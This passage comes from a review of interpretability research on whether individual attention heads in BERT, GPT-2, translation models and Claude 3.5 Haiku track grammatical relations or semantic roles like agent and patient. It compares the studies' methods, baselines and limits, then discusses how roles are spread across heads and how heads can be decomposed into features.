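| Subject | the **tiger** punched | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | – | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The noun-modifier head is practically no better than its baseline. The direct-object head avoids 78% of the baseline's errors, which no rule based on a single distance could do.

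No single head does well across all grammatical relations. The best one finds the governing word 34.5% of the time, only eight percentage points better than always choosing the next word. But some heads do well on several relations. Head 10 in layer 4 is the best head for noun modifiers, adjectives, auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries. In all four, the dependent usually comes shortly before its governing word, so this head may simply attend to the next important noun or verb.

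Clark and colleagues' results don't show whether the direct-object head attends to patients or only to direct objects. The direct object of "punched" is the patient in an active sentence, but in a passive sentence the patient is the subject, and passive subjects are not among the relations they list. The relation closest to the agent is the subject, and the best head for it beats the baseline by just 13 points.

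### Coreference, and many heads together

Clark and colleagues also tested coreference, which depends more on meaning. Two phrases corefer if they refer to the same thing, as "the tiger" and "it" might. For each phrase that corefers with an earlier one, they checked whether its main word gave the most weight to the main word of such an earlier phrase.

The best head for coreference, in layer 5, was right 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest other phrase was right 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest phrase with the same main word 52%. A simple set of rules that also compares number, gender and person scored 69%. The head did relatively well on phrases built around common nouns, scoring 58% against 40% for matching the main word, and Clark and colleagues suggest that it can match synonyms. This is good evidence that a head can follow something other than distance or grammar, but it doesn't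 show that heads track semantic roles, because two mentions of a tiger corefer whichever role the tiger has.

To find out how much grammar the heads contain between them, the researchers trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all 144. In its simplest form, the probability that word $j$ depends on word $i$ is

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k} w_k\, \alpha^{k}_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^{k}_{ji}\right)$$

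where $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $k$, and $w_k$ and $u_k$ are learned numbers that set how much the classifier relies on that head in each direction. A second version lets these numbers depend on the two words, so that it can rely on the determiner head for "the" and on the direct-object head for "panther". It found the right governing word 77% of the time.

Some of that score comes from the training and from the word vectors that the second version receives. But a network given the same word vectors and the distance between the words, without any attention weights, did much worse. The same classifier also did much worse when it used a BERT whose layers had random weights. BERT's attention as a whole therefore contains far more information about grammar than its best single head does.

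### Translation models and larger versions of BERT

Voita and colleagues called a head syntactic only if its accuracy on a relation was at least 10 percentage points higher than a baseline that always picks the word at the most common distance. They tested four relations, in both directions, in the encoders of their translation models, and used an automatic parser to identify the correct links. The table shows the best head and the baseline for two English-to-Russian models, one trained on WMT, a standard collection of translated texts, and the other on film subtitles.

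| Attention from → to | WMT: head / baseline | Subtitles: head / baseline |
|---|---|---|
| verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| verb → object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| object → verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
| adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

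Subject and object relations pass the test in both models. Adjective relations pass in only one direction and in only one model, and adverb relations pass in neither model. A fixed margin works poorly as a test when the baseline is already high. BERT's particle head beats its baseline by 7.7 points and would fail, although it removes about 90% of the baseline's errors.

The best head for finding a verb's subject is much more accurate in the subtitle model than in the WMT model. Voita and colleagues suggest this is because grammatical person varies more in subtitles. About 91% of subjects in the WMT data are in the third person, compared with 47% in the subtitles. Russian verb endings change with the person of the subject. If that explanation is right, the head learned to find subjects because translating into Russian requires the correct verb ending, which depends on the grammatical subject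 rather than on who performs the action.

These heads were also among the last that Voita and colleagues pruned. An encoder pruned to 17 of its 48 heads still had at least one head for every function they had identified. Of the studies of grammar described so far, only theirs connects what a head attends to with how much the model depends on that head.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated Clark's test on the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer. Each model has 384 heads, so the best head might score well by luck. To check for this, the researchers also tested a BERT with random weights.

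| Relation | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Best fixed distance | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 11.8 |
| Oblique | 32.1 | 26.2 | 24.0 | 13.5 |

The best head in the random model always scores far below the fixed-distance rule, so luck in choosing among 384 heads can't explain the results for objects and subjects. As in Clark's results, the margin is large for objects, smaller for subjects and slight for adjectives.

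The last row matters most for semantic roles. The annotation scheme that Htut and colleagues used treats "by the tiger" in a passive sentence as an oblique, a category that also includes most phrases of time and place. The best head in BERT-large links obliques to their verbs only 32.1% of the time. The figure for passive agents alone could be higher or lower. Still, a head that tracked agents would have to find them both as subjects and as obliques, and heads are much less accurate on obliques than on objects.

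Htut and colleagues also looked for a head that captures the structure of a whole sentence. For each head, they built the tree with the largest total attention weight and compared it with the correct tree. The trees were only slightly more accurate than those made by linking every word to its neighbour, even though the method started from the correct root word.

Training BERT further on a task about meaning, judging whether one sentence follows from another, changed its heads' accuracy little. The best head for linking adverbial clauses to their verbs improved from 26.6% to 34.5% accuracy, while accuracy on objects fell from 86.4% to 83.0%.

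### Two heads and FrameNet's roles

Kovaleva and colleagues tested BERT-base on semantic roles directly. Using example sentences from FrameNet, they looked at the links between the word that evokes a situation and the situation's main participants. To keep the links clear, they used only sentences of up to 12 tokens and participants of up to three tokens. They also left out sentences in which the linked words were less than two tokens apart, so that a head attending to the next or previous token would not be mistaken for a role head. This left 473 sentences.

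Each head's score was the largest weight it gave to any linked pair in a sentence, averaged over the sentences:

$$s_h = \frac{1}{473}\sum_{n=1}^{473}\; \max_{(i,j)\, \in\, \text{links}_n} \alpha^{h}_{ij}$$

Two of the 144 heads stood out, with scores of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, both gave a high weight to "He" when updating "agitated".

Kovaleva and colleagues call this limited evidence, and it is quite weak. They point out that both scores are above the 99th percentile for all heads, but in any set of 144 heads, one or two will be. The scores are also low in absolute terms, since a score of 0.2 leaves four fifths of the attention for other tokens. With 12 words and two special tokens, evenly spread attention would give each token 0.07, and taking the largest of several weights raises the score further.

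The measure also combines all the roles, so a head that linked "sell" to the buyer, the seller and the goods alike would score well without distinguishing them. The study does not compare the heads with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance. It leaves out neighbouring words, which excludes the most common positional heads but not a head that tends to attend two or three places back.

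Since disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any of the language-understanding tasks, Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned BERT doesn't rely on this information. But the tasks may not require it. The researchers found that on two of them, BERT relied on a pair of heads that give high weights to words appearing in both input sentences. Comparing words is often enough to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, even though it can't distinguish "The tiger punched the panther" from "The panther punched the tiger".

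Disabling a single head also leaves the others active. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) classifies each head by whether it helps a task, interferes with it or makes no difference. In the language models tested, the same head could help or interfere depending on which other heads were active. Kovaleva's result therefore applies to these two heads with the other 142 active, and another head could have compensated for the loss.

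### A BERT head that distinguishes who gave from who received

The strongest evidence for a role head comes from Denning and colleagues. They used reversible sentences, such as "The man gave the woman the milk". Either person could plausibly be the agent, so a model can't guess the roles from the nouns.

Their 12 constructions vary in three ways:

- The sentence is active or passive.
- It follows the pattern "gave the woman the milk" or "gave the milk to the woman".
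- It is simple or a cleft, such as "It was the man who gave the woman the milk".

Each of the 12 constructions had two versions, one for each giver, and each version used 50 sets of words, for a total of 12 × 2 × 50 = 1,200 sentences. Denning and colleagues call the giver the agent and the receiver the patient, although many linguists would call the receiver a recipient.

For each head in BERT-base, the researchers recorded the attention weights among four words: the giver, the receiver, the verb and the thing given. Of the 12 ordered pairs, they excluded the two between the verb and the thing given because neither word refers to a person. This left ten weights per sentence.

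They then joined the ten weights from one sentence to the ten from another and trained a classifier to decide whether the two sentences had the same or reversed roles. They tried all 66 ways of holding out two of the 12 constructions for testing, with 9,000 training pairs and 200 test pairs each time. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

Several heads did much better than guessing. The best, head 5 in layer 11, had an average accuracy of 0.79. For comparison, the researchers trained similar classifiers on the hidden units of four models. These units were the coordinates of the vector for one token that can draw on the whole sentence, which was [CLS] in BERT and the final full stop in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. Most of these classifiers scored below 0.6, and the best used layer 5 of GPT-2 small.

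| Ways in which the two constructions differ | BERT, layer 11, head 5 | GPT-2 small, hidden units in layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.801 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 0.794 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.792 | 0.624 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.542 |

The head's accuracy barely changed as the constructions became less alike, though it should have fallen if the head tracked grammar and not roles. The hidden units in GPT-2 small were much less reliable. Their accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions were held out, and was at or below chance in nearly 35% of cases.

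Denning and colleagues also looked at the head's weights without the classifier. On average, the verb and the thing given both attended more to the giver than to the receiver, and the receiver attended more to the giver than the giver did to the receiver. This held in most constructions, whatever the grammatical positions of the two people. Unlike Clark's direct-object head, this head therefore seems to follow the giver even when the giver's grammatical relation changes.

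### How far the result goes

The human figure of 0.703 and the BERT head's 0.79 measure different things, so they don't show that people are worse than the head at identifying semantic roles. The human figure is the share of participants who rated sentence pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles. Participants weren't told to think about roles when rating similarity. The head's figure is the accuracy of a classifier trained on thousands of labelled pairs.

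A classifier can also succeed when the head's attention to the agent is small. Suppose a head updating "gave" always puts 0.06 of its weight on the giver, 0.03 on the receiver and 0.91 on [SEP]. A classifier could learn to identify the giver perfectly from this difference. The head could also do well on Clark's measure, which ignores [SEP]. But if the value vectors of the two people are similar in length, the head adds only a little more information about the giver than about the receiver, and not much about either. The accuracy of 0.79 shows that the weights differ consistently, but not by how much.

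The held-out constructions were also new combinations of features the classifier had already seen in training. Five of the 12 constructions are passive, so at least three passives remained in training whenever two constructions were held out. All the sentences describe one person transferring something to another, so the result may not extend to sentences about punching, buying or seeing.

Denning and colleagues tested heads only in BERT and didn't ablate any of them. Even if head 5 in layer 11 distinguishes giver from receiver in every sentence, it may have no effect on the words BERT predicts.

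The weak results for hidden units don't establish that, even though a head's output goes into the hidden units. The classifier saw only one token's vector, and the information might be in the vectors of the nouns or the verb. With other methods, researchers have found more information in the full stop's vector. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained linear classifiers to identify the subject and object of a sentence from the final layer's vector for the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy was high in all three models. However, every sentence had the form "the actor will see the chef", so the classifiers could succeed from word order alone. Word order would not have been enough in Denning's sentences, which may explain much of the difference in results.

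### A subject head in a model that is insensitive to roles

A head can attend to the right word while the model's predictions show little sign of it. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, tested this with 120 pairs of sentences such as these:

- The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress served during dinner yesterday.
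- The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer served during dinner yesterday.

Both contain the same words, but waitresses usually serve customers, so "served" should be more surprising in the second sentence. The researchers measured this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word:

$$\text{effect} = -\log_2 P(\text{served} \mid \text{reversed}) + \log_2 P(\text{served} \mid \text{plausible})$$

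A model that uses the roles should give a positive number, but GPT-2 small showed no clear effect. It did respond when the researchers swapped in a less suitable noun, changing "which illustrator the author had hired" to "which readers the author had hired". It therefore seems sensitive to which nouns go with "hired", but does not seem to use who did what to whom when it predicts "served".

One possible explanation is that the model confuses the two nouns. To check, Lee and colleagues looked for the head with the largest attention weight from the verb to its subject. Both nouns come before the verb in these sentences, so even a causal model can attend to either. The table shows the average weights in GPT-2 small and in RoBERTa-large, the model most sensitive to roles.

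| Model and head | To the subject, plausible | To the subject, reversed | To the object, plausible | To the object, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 3, head 10 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| RoBERTa-large, layer 13, head 16 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The GPT-2 head gave the subject an average of 0.52 of the verb's attention across all items, including those with a replaced noun. The weights hardly changed when the roles became implausible, so the head follows sentence structure rather than the plausibility of the roles. Lee and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small probably distinguishes the two roles but has trouble using them to judge the verb.

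The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The examples in the attention test all use active verbs, so a head that tracks subjects would give the same results as one that tracks agents. The study did include passives, such as "The hearty meal was devoured", but the attention results don't cover them.

Distance could also explain part of the result. In "the waitress served", the subject is the word just before the verb, where a previous-token head would attend. In "the author had hired", "had" comes between the subject and the verb, and the head still gave the subject about half of its attention in that group of sentences. This suggests the head doesn't only attend to the previous token, but Lee and colleagues don't compare it with a fixed-offset baseline. They also chose this head because it gave the most weight to subjects in the same sentences, which makes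 a high average less surprising.

Still, the result shows that a head's attention map can be a misleading guide to the model's behavior. From this head's map alone, one would expect GPT-2 small to notice when a sentence reverses the usual roles and has a customer serve a waitress.

### Causal tests in newer models

Activation patching copies a head's output from one prompt into another with a different correct answer, as in Quirke's arithmetic experiment. If the model's answer moves towards that of the first prompt, the head carries information that affects which of the two answers the model gives.

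*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) applies this to subject-verb agreement in several languages, using prompts that differ only in the subject pronoun and the verb form it requires. This identifies heads that help the model produce the right verb form, but it doesn't identify agent heads, because a verb agrees with its subject even when the subject is the patient, as in "They were punched".

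Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) ran the closest test of semantic roles in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*. They studied three Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters and a Llama model with about 1 billion. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the words that introduce a role. The model should predict a destination such as "office" after "The courier delivered the package to the", and an instrument such as "truck" after "The courier delivered the package with the". They kept only the pairs in which the model completed both prompts correctly.

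Patching every connection in a model would take too long, so they estimated the effects. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$S_{u \to v} = \Delta_u \cdot \bar{g}_v$$

Here $\Delta_u$ is the difference between $u$'s outputs on the two prompts. The vector $\bar{g}_v$ measures how strongly the model's error responds to a change in $v$'s input, averaged over five steps between the two prompts. Their product approximates how much the error would change if $v$ received $u$'s output from the wrong prompt.

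The researchers kept the 200 strongest connections for each role and called the result a circuit. In Pythia-1B, the circuits for the four roles they report in most detail had only 31 to 36 components each, and the top 20 components held between 89.7% and 91.7% of their circuit's total score. The researchers describe the circuits as highly localised, but the top 20 would hold 61% even if the score were spread evenly over 33 components.

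The components also include feed-forward networks. Pythia-1B has 128 heads and 16 feed-forward networks, so a list of 20 components need not contain many heads. The main components in Pythia-1B and the Llama model overlapped by 51%, and much of this overlap probably comes from the feed-forward networks. Both models have 16 layers, so each feed-forward network has a natural counterpart in the same layer of the other model. Heads are numbered arbitrarily in models trained separately, so head 3 in one need not correspond to head 3 in the other.

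The test covers eight roles, but not agent or patient: beneficiary, instrument, goal, source, path, location, time and topic. Prepositions introduce the roles in the example prompts, so a model could succeed by learning which nouns tend to follow "to the" and "with the". Aljaafari and colleagues checked this for location and instrument by rephrasing the prompts. Their measures changed little, so the circuits are unlikely to depend on one exact phrase. But the agent, verb and object stay the same within each pair, so the method can't show whether the circuit connects the new noun to the event or only to the preposition.

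Griffiths and Musolesi did test the agent role, but they removed feed-forward neurons instead of heads. Neurons that responded selectively to agents were important for answering questions about roles in their smallest models, but interfered in their largest, which had 57 million parameters. There is little evidence from heads in bigger models. Wind (2026), in *Prometheus Mind*, selected heads in Qwen3-4B that attend to verbs or objects, but checked them on at most 48 examples and didn't ablate them.

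The table compares the main studies by what a clean match between a head and a role would require.

| Study | What it tested | Right word across constructions | Better than distance alone | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Grammar, coreference | Not tested | Yes, for some relations | Not tested |
| Voita and colleagues | Grammar | Not tested | Yes, for subjects and objects | Yes, among the last heads pruned |
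| Htut and colleagues | Grammar | Not tested | Yes, for some relations | Not tested |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | FrameNet roles | Not tested | Only neighbouring words ruled out | None found |
| Denning and colleagues | Giver and receiver | Yes, in 12 constructions | Yes, by design of the sentences | Not tested |
| Lee and colleagues | Subject and object of active verbs | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
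| Aljaafari and colleagues | Eight roles, without agent or patient | Rephrasing, for two roles | Not tested for single heads | Yes, for groups of components |

None of these studies meets all three requirements for a single head. Denning's head comes closest, and the missing experiment would be fairly simple. The experimenter could give BERT "The woman was given the milk by the man", followed by a sentence with a blank for the person who gave it. They would then swap the attention weights that head 5 in layer 11 places on the man and the woman, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether BERT becomes more likely to fill in "woman". If it doesn't, they could swap the weights in all the heads that distinguished the two roles, in case the others compensate for the change in one.

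## Why a semantic role is rarely the work of one head

Head 5 in layer 11 of BERT separated givers from receivers better than any other head that Denning and colleagues tested, but it probably depends on computation elsewhere in the model. A role depends on several cues, and the earlier layers have already changed every vector the head uses. Training also does little to make a model reserve one head for one role.

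### Prediction rewards shortcuts

Language models learn by predicting words, without labels for agents or patients. A head that finds agents is useful only when knowing the agent improves a prediction and a simpler rule would have picked the wrong word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nearest noun before the verb is the agent in 90% of clauses, and that knowing the agent changes the best prediction in 5% of clauses, whether or not that noun is the agent. Replacing a head that attends to the nearest preceding noun with a perfect agent head would then improve predictions in only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of clauses.

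A model can also use word meanings as a shortcut. In "The ball was kicked by the boy", an example from Denning and colleagues, only the boy could plausibly do the kicking, so the model can ignore the grammar. They suspect that such shortcuts rarely fail in ordinary text.

One of their experiments fits this account. Using 94 simple sentences and their variants, they compared whole-sentence vectors in BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. The similarity between two vectors reflected whether the sentences had the same grammar, but not whether their roles were the same or reversed. Training produces some role information, as Griffiths and Musolesi showed with their readout, but that information seems to shape these vectors less than grammar does.

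If distance is such a good substitute because of English word order, heads should rely on it less in languages with freer order. In German, "Den Panther schlug der Tiger" means that the tiger hit the panther. The panther comes first, but the article "den" marks it as the object. There is little evidence on whether heads rely less on distance in such languages, since the studies by Kovaleva, Denning, Lee, Aljaafari and their colleagues all tested roles in English. *Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) compared English, German and Arabic versions of BERT, but only for the direction of attention, not roles. In all three, early layers attended mostly to preceding tokens and later layers to following ones.

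Raganato's translation models, with seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer fixed by position, translated German into English almost as well as models with learned heads. An encoder therefore doesn't need to learn many heads that depend on the words to handle German's freer word order, although the fixed heads' values could still carry case information from an article to its noun.

Case marking might not produce agent heads either. In the German passive "Der Panther wurde vom Tiger geschlagen", the panther is the patient but takes the article "der", which marks subjects. A head that followed case would track subjects, just as a head in an English model might. The shortcut explanation is plausible, but testing it properly would require training the same model on several languages and comparing how well its heads find agents.

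### Word order and voice

In the tiger and panther sentences, finding the agent requires knowing both which noun comes first and whether the verb is active or passive.

| | Tiger comes first | Panther comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The tiger punched the panther. **Agent: tiger** | The panther punched the tiger. **Agent: panther** |
| Passive | The tiger was punched by the panther. **Agent: panther** | The panther was punched by the tiger. **Agent: tiger** |

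Every row and every column contains both answers, so neither cue identifies the agent alone. Adding up separate evidence from the two cues doesn't work either. Suppose that word order contributes $p$ if the tiger comes first and $p'$ if the panther does, that voice contributes $c$ for active and $c'$ for passive, and that a positive total means the tiger is the agent. The table then requires

$$p + c > 0, \qquad p' + c' > 0, \qquad p + c' < 0, \qquad p' + c < 0$$

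The first two conditions add up to $p + p' + c + c' > 0$, and the last two to $p + p' + c + c' < 0$, which is impossible.

An attention score can combine the cues because it multiplies a query by a key. But the query or the key must first contain information about whether the verb is active or passive, and "punched" starts with the same word vector in all four sentences. A first-layer head could still get these four right by favouring nouns one place before the verb or three places after it, but that rule fails for "The tiger often punched the panther", where "tiger" is two places before the verb.

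Two heads in different layers could solve the problem more generally. This example uses invented numbers and does not describe a circuit found in a trained model. Suppose that one coordinate, $v$, of a verb's vector records the verb's voice, and that "punched" starts with $v = 1$, meaning active voice.

1. An early head attends to the previous token. It adds −2 to $v$ if that token is "was" and 0 otherwise, so "punched" ends up with $v = -1$ in the passive sentences.
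2. A later head uses $v$ in the query for "punched". The key for each noun contains a number $o$, which is 1 if the noun comes before the verb and −1 if it comes after. The score is $2vo$.

The table shows the result if the two nouns are the only tokens that compete for attention.

| Sentence | $v$ | Score of first noun | Score of second noun | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther. | 1 | 2 | −2 | 98% on "tiger" |
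| The panther punched the tiger. | 1 | 2 | −2 | 98% on "panther" |
| The tiger was punched by the panther. | −1 | −2 | 2 | 98% on "panther" |
| The panther was punched by the tiger. | −1 | −2 | 2 | 98% on "tiger" |

The later head's map would look like that of a perfect agent head. But if the early head were removed, $v$ would stay at 1 in every sentence, and the later head would put 98% of its attention weight on the patient in both passives. The early head's map would show only attention to the previous token.

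*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this arrangement Q-composition, because one head's output changes a later head's query. In K-composition, it changes the later head's keys. In the passive sentences, the agent's token has to attend back to the verb, so a causal model would need K-composition to put the voice in the key for "punched".

Trained models do combine heads in this way. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", who receives the drink. Earlier researchers traced how GPT-2 small finds the name, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks some of the heads involved into smaller components:

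1. A duplicate-token head attends from the second "John" to the first and records the repetition.
2. A second type of head, called an S-inhibition head, turns this into a signal to avoid "John".
3. The signal enters the queries of name-mover heads, which attend to the remaining name and copy it.

In the duplicate-token head, a component that responds to "John" contributed most to the attention between the two copies of the name. Removing such components greatly weakened that attention. The decomposition contained no component specific to "Mary". The model finds the receiver here by ruling out the repeated name, so even this chain of heads need not represent the role of receiver.

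### Later layers attend to mixtures of words

When a head in layer 11 attends to "man", it draws on a vector that ten layers of attention have already mixed with other words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT-base on 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens. They calculated how strongly the vector of token $j$ after layer $l$ responds to small changes in each input token $i$, and converted the results into shares:

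$$c_{ij}^{(l)} = \frac{\left\|\partial x_j^{(l)} / \partial x_i^{(0)}\right\|}{\sum_k \left\|\partial x_j^{(l)} / \partial x_k^{(0)}\right\|}$$

A token's own share is $c_{jj}^{(l)}$.

| After layer | Median share of the token's own input | Tokens for which another input has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The final share of 10.7% is still about six times what an even split among 58 tokens would give. Most of the rest came from nearby words, even though nothing in BERT's design favours them.

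The vectors also stay recognisable. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn each final vector back into its input vector, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same input. This identified 93% of tokens correctly, though the input vectors include position, which may have made the match easier. It is still reasonable to say that a late head attends to "man". But by then the vector for "man" may include the information that he is the giver, so a head that seems to work out roles may only be using information that earlier layers added.

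Pascual and colleagues applied the same measure to the output of each head in BERT-base, using 1,800 examples of up to 64 tokens. For 90% of heads, the attention weights had a correlation above 0.85 with the contributions of the vectors the head received. The correlation with the contributions of the original input words was much lower. After four layers it was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25.

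They also found that heads attending to [SEP] draw on context from the whole input, and concluded that BERT stores general context there. The no-op explanation can still be true, because the shares show where a head's output comes from and add up to 1 even when that output is small. Kobayashi and colleagues found that [SEP] usually adds little.

Mixing can also explain attention that makes no sense from the words alone. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends to items that don't fit with one another. They gave the model 185 sentences, each saying that five cities were in the same country when one was not. In 98% of cases, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

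In a text about a trip to Zambia, however, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and copied information about Zambia into the vector for "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Across replacements with the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27. This is direct evidence that a head can respond to information that a word's vector has picked up from elsewhere in the text.

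### Where information comes from and what moves

An attention map shows which tokens a head attends to, but not what information it takes from them. Elhage and colleagues separate these by grouping a head's four matrices into two pairs. The query-key circuit, $W^Q (W^K)^\top$, sets the attention weights. The value-output circuit, $W^V W^O$, turns each token's vector $x$ into the vector $f(x)$, which the head multiplies by the token's attention weight.

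Suppose that a first-layer head gives "tiger" and "panther" half its weight each when it updates "punched". If we ignore position, its output is $0.5 f(\text{tiger}) + 0.5 f(\text{panther})$ whichever animal did the punching. To record who punched whom, the model has to treat the two nouns differently. For example, one head could attend to agents and another to patients, with each writing to a different set of coordinates. Even a perfect agent head would then supply only the agent, and the model would need the other head to supply the patient.

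The separation also limits what one head can express. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, one of a head's circuits determines how strongly the current word attends to an earlier word, and the other determines how the earlier word affects the prediction of the next word. If a head makes "mind" more likely in "keep … in mind" and "bay" more likely in "keep … at bay", it must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in these models. Larger models can correct them with other heads and feed-forward networks.

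Heads that copy gender, number and tense from nearby words also appeared in models slightly larger than those in the paper. This copying helps with pronouns and verb forms, so a head that attends to every agent could be copying only grammatical number.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose the values of "tiger", "punched" and "panther" are single numbers, 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens whenever an input has at least two more tokens than a value vector has coordinates. BERT's value vectors have 64 coordinates, so with 128 tokens there are at least 63 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output.

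Removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output also removed the peak of attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers, as the no-op account would predict. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that a head's queries and keys limit which sets of weights it can produce, so the size of the keys matters too. The problem hardly affects the role tests, whose sentences are much shorter than 64 tokens.

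### One head with several functions, one function across several heads

The list of an attention head's functions can depend on which texts researchers examine. Luger and colleagues looked again at a Claude 3.5 Haiku head that earlier work had studied for its part in counting the width of a line of text. On a broad range of texts, it did three unrelated things:

- It attended from the second part of a year to the first, as from "776" to "1" in 1776.
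- It linked the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".
- It attended from one line break to an earlier one.

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. Even in the simplest behaviour, the head unexpectedly attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

A function can also be spread over several heads. In attention superposition, a layer implements more functions than it has heads, so each function uses parts of several heads and each head serves several functions. Researchers have built small models that do this. Superposition is harder to show in a language model, because several heads can also share a function by each doing the same thing.

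### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

If heads are the wrong unit, a natural step is to break them into smaller ones. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start with the attention score. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned list. A feature is a direction that tends to be active for one kind of content, such as names of aunts and uncles. If $a_m(i)$ is the strength of feature $m$ at token $i$ and $u_m$ its direction, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

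$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{m,n} a_m(i)\, a_n(j)\; u_m W^Q (W^K)^\top u_n^\top + \text{remainder}$$

The remainder contains constants and whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The researchers list the largest terms to see why a head attended where it did. They also calculate how much each head contributes to one feature's effect on another by combining the head's attention weight with what its value-output circuit moves.

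In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single attention weight often had several independent causes. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Some heads attend to "Sue" partly because it follows an earlier "Mary" and partly because both tokens have features for the name of an aunt or uncle.

A similar prompt about Aunt Sally shows that many heads can share one function. To stop the model from completing the name, the researchers had to weaken the aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many. They suggest that later heads otherwise act as backups, which may also have happened when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled their role heads.

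Some heads in the same model check whether two things match. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if they match, and another group does so if they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Although these checks involve groups of heads, scaling up the output of just one such head reversed the answer.

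The method explains scores one pair of tokens at a time, but softmax makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores too. Explaining why "tiger" got most of the weight may therefore also require explaining why "panther" didn't. The analysis also leaves out the effect of position, which is a serious gap for roles in English. In some cases, the part that the analysis didn't capture hid the earlier steps.

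### Splitting heads into simpler units

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, a method that replaces a whole attention layer with a large set of small heads trained to reproduce the layer's output. Each head can write in only one direction, and only a few are active at each token. For Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 in each layer, with 64 active at each token. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the 32 in each layer, with 128 active.

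Many Lorsa heads have narrower functions than ordinary heads. One in Pythia continues repeated text only when the next word is "you", and it draws almost equally on two of the model's original induction heads. In Llama, three Lorsa heads together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

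To measure superposition, He and colleagues counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each Lorsa head in Pythia.

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1/2 |
| 2 | about 1/4 |
| 3 | about 1/8 |
| More than 3 | about 1/8 |

By this count, about half of the units span several heads. Elsewhere the paper gives the figure as about 25%, which matches the share of units that need three or more.

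A year later, Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. They set a stricter standard, under which a behaviour must be hard to understand from any one head but clear when several are viewed together. The "you" unit wouldn't qualify, since both original heads are recognisable induction heads. The figures in He's paper are good evidence that heads share functions, but weaker evidence that the functions are hidden in the way superposition implies.

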